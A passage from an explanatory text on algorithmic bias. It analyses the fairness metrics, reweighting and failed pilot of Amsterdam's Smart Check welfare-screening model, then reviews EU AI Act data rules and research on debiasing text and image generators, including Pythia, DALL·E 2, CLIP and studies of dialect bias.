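
"Investigation worthy" is also a vaguer label than fraud, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret it subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that if caseworkers had wrongly suspected people from one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same. This would be label bias, as in the lender's collections records.

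### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse published these rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, before any reweighting:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of the measures, but the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant.

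The rates also give the share of each group labelled "investigation worthy", known as the group's *base rate*. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. Dividing 17.68 by 43.88 shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation, so the group's base rate was about 60%. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 47%.

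Two more quantities follow: precision, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate, and *recall*, another name for the true positive rate.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Recall | 59.2% | 44.4% |

These base rates are far above the 7% seen in ordinary practice, so they can't be the share of all Amsterdam's applicants with a problem. They could reflect real differences in how often people made errors, or they could arise because caseworkers suspected some people more readily than others. If caseworkers did, every figure in both tables would be affected by that bias.

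### Why the measures disagree

An identity links the false positive rate to the other three quantities. The share of a group that the model flags correctly is its base rate times recall. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group that should not be flagged gives:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

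For non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.592, or 43.9%. If precision and recall had been the same for Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have been 0.89 × 0.50 × 0.592, or 26.3%. The difference in base rates alone would have produced a gap of more than 17 percentage points.

The identity implies a more general theorem. If two groups have different base rates, and the model flags some people in each group correctly and others wrongly, its precision, recall and false positive rate can't all be equal across the groups. If precision and recall are equal, the model also flags the groups at different rates, because the share flagged is the base rate × recall ÷ precision.

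The theorem doesn't imply Lighthouse's stronger claim that any attempt to reduce bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose a better model correctly flagged 40 and wrongly flagged 10 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, and correctly flagged 30 and wrongly flagged 8 of every 100 Dutch applicants. With base rates of 60% and 47%, all four gaps between the groups would shrink, though none would close: the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 10, in false discovery rates from 6 to 1, in the share flagged from 18 to 12, and in false positive share from 4 to 2.

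A model that much better would probably need more informative features or more reliable labels. Reweighting adds neither, so it is more likely to improve one measure and worsen another.

### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share so that wrongful investigations would burden every group equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

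The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate. Staff only need the number of applicants in each group and the results of the flagged cases. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applicants were in the clear, which means checking at least some of them.

But an equal false positive share doesn't give honest applicants in both groups an equal chance of avoiding a flag. With the base rates above, a false positive share of 15% in both groups would mean a false positive rate of 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. The difference matters less if nearly all applicants are honest. With base rates of 8% and 5%, the same 15% share would give false positive rates of 16.3% and 15.8%.

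The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

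### How reweighting works

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they turned to reweighting. The standard formula, also used in the chest X-ray example, gives extra weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if group and label were unrelated.

In a hypothetical set of 100 past investigations, 60 were of people with a Western nationality and 40 were of people with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 25 cases in each group "investigation worthy", or 42% of the Western cases and 63% of the non-Western ones.

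| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, worthy | 25 | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 1.20 | 30 |
| Western, not worthy | 35 | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.35 = 0.86 | 30 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 25 | 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80 | 20 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 15 | 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33 | 20 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worthy. Knowing someone's group no longer helps to predict the label, so training is less likely to make the model rely on features that merely reveal the group. Every label stays as it was, including any that a prejudiced caseworker got wrong. The formula also doesn't include false positives, so the developers have to test the new model to find out how reweighting affects them.

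Amsterdam's weights went in the same direction. Among cases worth investigating, the city gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. It did not try to correct for sex or any other characteristic.

Setting a separate threshold for each group, the correction that Cruz and Hardt found so effective, would have been legally difficult. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that with few exceptions a protected characteristic such as nationality can't be an explicit factor in decisions covered by discrimination law. With reweighting, the developers use nationality to weight the training data, but it isn't an input to the finished model.

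### Success in testing

The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. It also treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants alike, although the weights did not use Dutch nationality directly. In internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

The model did worse by other measures. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often, and reweighting made the model more likely to flag people with a Western nationality, which would tend to add weaker cases to those flagged. Before the change, the model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.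 Men were just as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2020, a researcher named Goedhart, working for the city of Amsterdam with advice from the national statistics office (CBS), compared several methods for making algorithms fairer between groups. According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, she concluded that the methods don't always work as promised, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

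### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to the city's register entry. An enforcement officer checked each flag before a colleague began a full investigation, and a third employee made the final decision.

The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.

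The published accounts differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. The joint article reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse's technical analysis states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so no direct comparison was possible.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about a year to keep testing and refining it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

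### Why too many people were flagged

The threshold is the most likely reason for the extra investigations. About half the training cases deserved investigation, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. In the training data, a score at the threshold of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and the features are otherwise just as informative, those odds must be multiplied by 7 ÷ 93, which gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. An applicant who only just crossed the threshold would usually not deserve investigation.

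Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags overall. Whether it would have restored equality between groups is less clear, because there is no obvious reason why a threshold that is too low for everyone would reverse a bias.

### Why the bias reversed

A distribution shift is one possible cause. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022, and both groups differed from the people caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Some of the X-ray networks were also no longer fair when applied to patients from a new hospital.

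The reweighting may also have overcorrected for nationality. That wouldn't easily explain the results for women, since the weights weren't based on sex and the tests had shown no improvement for men. Something else probably changed as well, unless the difference was due to chance.

With so few applications, the gap could well be due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would be about one in thirty. The percentage gap is the same in both cases, so judging whether it is due to chance also requires knowing the number of people involved.

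The label could also be responsible. Caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, as the model was in the pilot. In both cases, city staff decided which flags were wrong. If they cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily than other people with similar files, the model and the caseworkers would both appear to have flagged too many of them. The figures would look the same if the evidence against those applicants really was weaker.

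The city gave Lighthouse results for eight ways of grouping applicants, on the training and test data, the earlier trial and the pilot, both with and without reweighting. This makes some of the explanations testable:

- Comparing the two versions of the model on the pilot applicants would help show whether reweighting caused the reversal or the original model would have produced it too.
- A group's false positive share is the share flagged times the false discovery rate. Looking at each separately would show whether the model had become more suspicious of Dutch applicants, or whether staff were dismissing more of the flags against them.

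Neither comparison can distinguish a biased label from a real difference between applicants. To do that, the city would have needed reviewers who didn't know the applicant's sex or nationality, and checks on a random sample of people the model hadn't flagged.

### What the journalists could not check

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports believes this was the first arrangement of its kind.

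Lighthouse had to trust the numbers the city supplied. It saw no sign that they were false, and they largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The greater problem was that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. The conclusions were the same in substance, but small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

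### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to a screening process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the difficult part of the decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

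The comparison with caseworkers partly supports Berkers and Chen. The city measured the bias in its human process only because it was building a model, and most organisations never measure theirs. But the pilot gave no evidence that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers. The model reproduced their pattern of bias and sent more people to investigators.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, objected to the project before there were any results. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that the existing process discriminates too, and says the council has always said so.

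Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might hide bias against smaller groups. For example, a model could wrongly flag 10% of both Western and non-Western applicants, but the non-Western figure could be an average of 5% for men and 15% for women. Correcting for sex as well would leave the same problem among, say, migrant women in certain postcodes. Each division also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes it harder to tell bias from chance.

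More fundamentally, De Zwart objected to judging people by data on the past behaviour of others. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Harry Bodaar, the policy adviser who had helped develop Smart Check, said of using AI to evaluate applications, "We're not going to do that anymore."

Weerts's account of Dutch law helps explain why better metrics wouldn't have satisfied the critics. A rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. The Participation Council's complaint was essentially that Smart Check wasn't necessary. Equal false positive shares could not have resolved that complaint, and Weerts stresses that no metric can replace the legal test.

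### What EU law asks of training data

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). A model that screens welfare applications would very probably count as high-risk.

Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, developers must keep track of where their data came from, why it was first collected, how it was labelled, and what they assume it measures. They must look for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the people and setting in which the system will operate.

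Smart Check's weaknesses closely match this list. The label was subjective, and the training cases looked very different from ordinary applications. Article 10 allows training on such cases, since a combination of datasets can meet the standard, but the developers would have to address the mismatch. Article 10 doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so Amsterdam would still have had to choose its own.

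These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, postponed them:

| Systems | Date when the high-risk rules apply |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as welfare screening | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Systems covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Systems for public authorities already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

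An older system has to comply sooner if its developers make significant changes to its design after the rules start to apply.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

To reweight its records, Amsterdam had to know the nationality of people in the training data, even though the model didn't use it. EU data protection law places special restrictions on some kinds of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, health and religion. Nationality isn't on the list, but sorting people into Western and non-Western comes close to recording their ethnic origin.

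The AI Act makes an exception for correcting bias, which the 2026 amendments moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. It lets the developer of a high-risk system use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. There are six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the developer applies up-to-date privacy protections such as replacing names with codes.
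- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

The amendments extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. They have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). These groups may rely on the exception, but it does not require them to look for bias. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the European Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity, but legislators restored the stricter one. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the strict test in January.

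The duty to delete the data could make it harder to detect returning bias in a case like Amsterdam's. The city appeared to have corrected the bias before the pilot, and a developer in that position might have to delete the records then. To discover that the bias had returned, it would need to collect the same kind of sensitive information from the new applicants and show again that this was strictly necessary.

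## Text and image generators: changing what they learn from

Amsterdam's developers adjusted the weights of 3,400 past investigations, but a text or image generator learns from far more material than anyone could check. It also produces sentences or pictures instead of a score, and there is often no single correct output to compare them with. A picture of a nurse can show a man or a woman, so researchers have to look for bias across many outputs, for example by counting how many of the nurses are women.

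### Pretraining and later training

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text called a *corpus*. If "he" follows "the engineer said" more often than "she" does, the model learns to treat "he" as more likely. In *Pythia* (2023), Stella Biderman and colleagues released a set of language models for research, each pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 used hundreds of millions of them.

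Developers then train the model further on a much smaller amount of material. In *fine-tuning*, they choose examples for it to learn from. In training with *human feedback*, people rate the model's answers, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A developer can change the data used in pretraining or fine-tuning, but repeating pretraining to fix a bias is rarely affordable. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, note that fine-tuning is often the only feasible way to test a change in the data because pretraining costs so much. Their fine-tuning data came to 18.7 million tokens, or one for every 16,000 that a Pythia model learned from in pretraining. They also used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because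 it trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged.

### Filtering, rebalancing and swapping words

Filtering removes unwanted material, such as insults or stereotypes. Rebalancing can mean reweighting examples, as in Amsterdam, or leaving some out. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of sentences with the group changed. If the corpus contains "The surgeon washed his hands", the developers add "The surgeon washed her hands", so that "surgeon" no longer helps predict the pronoun.

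Görge and colleagues combined filtering with word swapping. Their text contained 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women. They used a language model to find sentences with strong stereotypes and removed 13,452 of them, then made versions of other sentences with female words in place of male ones.

A program that swaps words from a list makes many mistakes. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", and changing the sex of a historical figure makes a sentence false. The researchers therefore built a more careful version that used a language model to check grammar and facts. They measured how much each version reduced the imbalance between groups, and a person judged whether it had handled 100 sentences correctly, including any it left unchanged.

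| | Simple: imbalance reduced by | Simple: correct decisions | Careful: imbalance reduced by | Careful: correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 44% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| Age | 85% | 23% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | 47% | 6% | 7% | 46% |

The careful version worked well only for gender. English pronouns often reveal a person's sex even when it is irrelevant, but writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters. Changing "Muslim" to "Buddhist" in a sentence about Ramadan produces nonsense, so the careful version left most such sentences unchanged.

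### The DALL·E 2 filter that removed more women

Filtering can also create bias. Before training DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its filters to catch nearly all of these pictures, even if that meant removing many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the rules.

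To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full dataset and another on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced almost exclusively images of men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of them, and the filter itself may have been biased. (OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives similar explanations for a later model.) After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent, which confirmed that the filters had affected women more.

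The company corrected this by reweighting. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two-thirds of what remains, but counting every dog twice in training restores the balance.

OpenAI didn't want to choose by hand which kinds of picture to reweight. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and used the result to set the image's weight:

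weight = probability that the image is from the full dataset ÷ probability that it is from the filtered dataset

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the full dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one, so a dog's weight is 1/2 ÷ 1/3, or 1.5. A cat's weight is 1/2 ÷ 2/3, or 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat. The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work, because if it learned exactly which images the filters removed, every remaining image would get the same weight and the imbalance would remain.

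With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in captions were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered version of GLIDE with the weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered version on the prompts that had shown the problem. But OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for the people in the generated pictures.

The reweighting was meant only to undo the effect of the filters, and the unfiltered model had also favoured men. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that DALL·E 2 generated mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", and that OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's own associations unchanged.

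### Balancing a billion captioned images

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to remove bias that was in the data from the start. They worked with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP doesn't generate anything itself, but developers use it as a component of many other systems.

The researchers distinguished between two kinds of bias in the data:

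representation bias = |target share of a group − its actual share of the images|

association bias = |share of men's images with a given label − share of women's images with it|

If the target is 50% and men appear in 80% of the images, the representation bias is 0.3. If 5% of the images of men and 1% of the images of women show a pilot, the association bias for pilots is 0.04. The researchers used the largest difference when there were several groups and occupations.

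Their balancing program selected about 90% of the data and brought both biases close to zero. A second version also removed the link between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. The researchers reasoned that even if the data showed equal numbers of male and female pilots, CLIP might still associate cockpits with machines, and machines with men.

They trained more than 150 models, each on 1 billion image-caption pairs. Some models used either the original or the balanced data throughout, and others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training.

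The researchers measured representation bias by testing whether the models favoured "man" or "woman" as a description of ordinary pictures, most of which gave no reason to prefer either. Balancing the data reduced the bias, and the second version often helped more. The last data the model trained on mattered most, even if it was only a tenth of the total. Fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore fix this kind of bias, though further training on unbalanced data would probably bring it back.

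Association bias was harder to remove. It fell gradually as the amount of balanced data grew, whether that data came first or last in training, so a short period of fine-tuning helped much less. Also breaking the link with objects made the results worse, probably because the program couldn't satisfy so many requirements at once. The researchers recommend using balanced data from the start of training.

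They then trained SigLIP, a newer type of model, on 10 billion examples from a higher-quality dataset. To test it, they showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a certain occupation. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often it chose men and how often it chose women, for the occupation with the largest difference.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
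| --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

In the first row, the rate at which the model chose the favoured sex fell from about 69% to about 65%. This is a modest improvement, given that the program was designed to remove the link between gender and occupation from the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data is not enough by itself.

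Balancing made the CLIP models better at recognising objects but worse at matching photographs to captions. The program had removed many pictures of people, which hardly matter in the usual tests of object recognition but make up over 40% of one of the caption-matching tests. With SigLIP and the better data, balancing no longer made caption matching worse. On the same test, the share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption in its top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

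### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

The Pythia researchers ran a similar experiment on text. They had saved copies of their models throughout pretraining and recorded the order of the data, so they could repeat the end of pretraining with a single change. They did this for four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the weights set during training). They repeated the last 7% of pretraining, or 21 billion tokens, in the same order but with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried replacing the pronouns in the last 21% of pretraining.

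Two tests measured gender bias. WinoBias has sentences about people's occupations and measures how often the model prefers the stereotypical pronoun. CrowS-Pairs has pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and measures how often the model finds the more stereotypical one more likely. An unbiased model would do so half the time.

Bias fell on both tests in all four models. On CrowS-Pairs, it fell most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Debiasing made the models only slightly worse at predicting text.

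Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the frequency of pronouns in the data affects bias. But developers couldn't adopt the same change as a remedy, because the altered text had no "he" at all. Counterfactual augmentation would keep both versions of each sentence, and its effect could be smaller. The CrowS-Pairs results also fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the test was responsible.

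### Fine-tuning on debiased text

Görge and colleagues used far less text than this to fine-tune three newer models, with 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared each model with its original version, as earlier studies had often done, and with a version fine-tuned on a similar amount of the same text without debiasing. The second comparison shows whether an improvement came from the debiasing or just from additional training.

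The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. BBQ tests whether the model relies on stereotypes when the text doesn't answer the question. For the last two columns, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" 100 times each, and the values show how far the results were from an even split between men and women.

| Fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | BBQ (ideal 0) | Stereotypically male jobs (ideal 0) | Stereotypically female jobs (ideal 0) |
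| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.641 | 0.112 | 0.29 towards men | 0.21 towards women |
| Original | 0.603 | 0.016 | 0.30 towards men | 0.10 towards women |
| Debiased, simple swapping | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.14 towards women | 0.35 towards women |
| Debiased, careful swapping | 0.625 | 0.077 | 0.03 towards women | 0.24 towards women |

Both debiased versions scored better than the untouched model on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. But fine-tuning on the original text improved both scores more, so the gains can't be attributed to debiasing. Debiasing also doesn't explain the model's loss of ability. Accuracy at choosing the most sensible ending to a description fell from 60.0% to 54.6% with careful swapping and to 53.6% with the original text.

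On the job sentences, fine-tuning on carefully swapped text nearly eliminated the preference for men in stereotypically male jobs, which the original text hadn't reduced. But it also strengthened the model's existing preference for women in stereotypically female jobs. The researchers had only changed male words to female ones, so the text contained more women in every kind of job, including nursing. In the smallest model, simple swapping turned a moderate preference for men in stereotypically male jobs into a larger preference for women.

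Görge and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small to override what the models had learned in pretraining. This explanation fits the CLIP results on association bias. The Pythia researchers changed over 1,000 times as much text and got a more consistent effect, though they also made a more extreme change and used different models.

### When a model contradicts its data

Debiasing the data would help little if the bias came from somewhere else. *The Bias Amplification Paradox* compares the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training pictures, starting with the question of why a model trained to match its data would exaggerate the biases in it.

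*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) looked for a starker mismatch, where the model's bias runs in the opposite direction to the data. ClinicalBERT is a language model that fills in missing words, and its developers trained it on notes from a US hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from these notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "refused" and "requested". Soetan then checked whether the same words were more or less common in each group's notes.

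Of 32 statistically significant differences from white men in the probabilities the model gave to words, 21 (65.6%) were in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in white patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

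The audit doesn't show that rebalancing would fail, because Soetan didn't retrain the model. It also compares ClinicalBERT's predictions, which depend on the rest of the sentence, with word frequencies across all the notes. Suppose "refused" is more common in Black patients' notes than in white patients' notes overall and in sentences about medication, but less common in sentences about meals. A model that had learned both patterns perfectly would seem to contradict the overall frequencies whenever the test sentence was about a meal.

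The bias could also come from the general text that BERT learned from before it was trained further on hospital notes to create ClinicalBERT. A patient's notes may rarely mention race, so what the model associates with the words "Black female" could have little to do with how doctors write about Black women.

The figures are fragile. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 differences. By its word counts, 13 of these contradict the notes and three agree with them. The other compares white women with white men, for whom the paper gives no separate counts. The frequencies for Hispanic patients are all multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of only about 2,400 words, where each use of a word adds 4.17. The model gave "agitated" a higher probability for Hispanic men than for white men, which counts as a contradiction because the word's frequency in the notes was 4.17 for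 Hispanic patients and 4.38 for white patients. One more use in the Hispanic patients' notes would have reversed the result.

To find out whether rebalancing works, someone would have to retrain ClinicalBERT on rebalanced notes and repeat the test. The CLIP and Pythia researchers did retrain their models, and bias fell in both cases. But the CLIP results support only a weaker version of Soetan's conclusion, because some association bias remained after the researchers balanced the data.

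### Human feedback and dialect

Developers rely heavily on later training to make language models less offensive. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that this training can remove the stereotypes a model expresses openly while leaving others in place.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, the tweet begins "I be so happy" and the translation begins "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers call the stereotypes measured this way covert. They measured overt stereotypes by asking about African Americans directly.

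Unlike GPT-3, its successor GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overt (African Americans) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (speakers of African American English) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more favourable, but the covert ones hardly changed, and not to a statistically significant degree. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment like Pythia's. Across the 12 models in the study, larger ones were better at processing African American English and had weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones.

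The stereotypes also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing errors suggested that the models weren't simply reacting to non-standard language.

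Hofmann and colleagues think the stereotypes come from the web pages used in pretraining, some of which mock African American English. Web pages also contain plenty of open racism, but developers know to filter that out and penalise it during later training. Common datasets for human feedback have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

Other stages of training may make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, which found that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pretraining data. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. The paper also cites a study by Mire and colleagues, in which reward models often favoured standard English and were on average about 4% less accurate on African American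 English texts. Human feedback could then teach a language model to avoid the dialect.

### Newer tests of dialect bias

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They generally rated the tweets in African American English worse, and the gap was larger when they were given both versions of a tweet side by side. The effect was not consistent across other versions of Llama, but it matters for any system that ranks people against each other.

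Telling the models which dialect they were reading widened the gap further. This seems to conflict with Hofmann's finding that overt bias was weaker, but Hofmann's team asked the models about African Americans, whereas Kondapally's team named the dialect and asked about a tweet. Later training may have taught the models to speak well of a racial group without teaching them to respect its dialect.

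Kondapally and colleagues also tried fine-tuning as a remedy. They took the rating a model gave the standard English version of each tweet and trained the model to give the other version the same rating. This is similar to counterfactual augmentation, except that it also specifies what the answer should be. It assumes the rating for standard English is the right one.

When Llama rated tweets separately, the fine-tuning reduced the gap on some traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its introduction and its summary diagram each list five, and only sophistication is on both lists. When the model compared tweets side by side, the fine-tuning did not help consistently across traits. The researchers also tried asking the model in the prompt to avoid bias, which often helped but was less reliable.

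These tests are recent, but all three main models came out in 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models. Haq and Saldías describe a similar pattern in a different kind of test by Bai and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and other models mostly refused to agree with stereotypes but showed implicit bias in every category tested, most strongly for race.

### Predicting what a change in the data will do

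Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match US labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues say that no existing training method achieves this. Making the share of women in the training data equal to the target is not enough. Developers have to try a change, train the model and measure the result.

Developers can train small models to estimate fairly accurately how well a larger one will predict text before they train it. Biderman and colleagues want similar forecasts for bias. They argue that researchers measure and try to correct bias in finished models without studying how it developed, and that each stage of training could strengthen, preserve or weaken it. A developer who saw a bias emerging during pretraining could rebalance the remaining data before the bias became established.

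They acknowledge the objection that developers can't wait for a theory while people are using the models, and accept that corrections after training are often necessary. OpenAI's reweighting was a useful correction that needed no theory of how bias develops. But its goal was easier than the one in the labour statistics example, because OpenAI had the unfiltered dataset to match.

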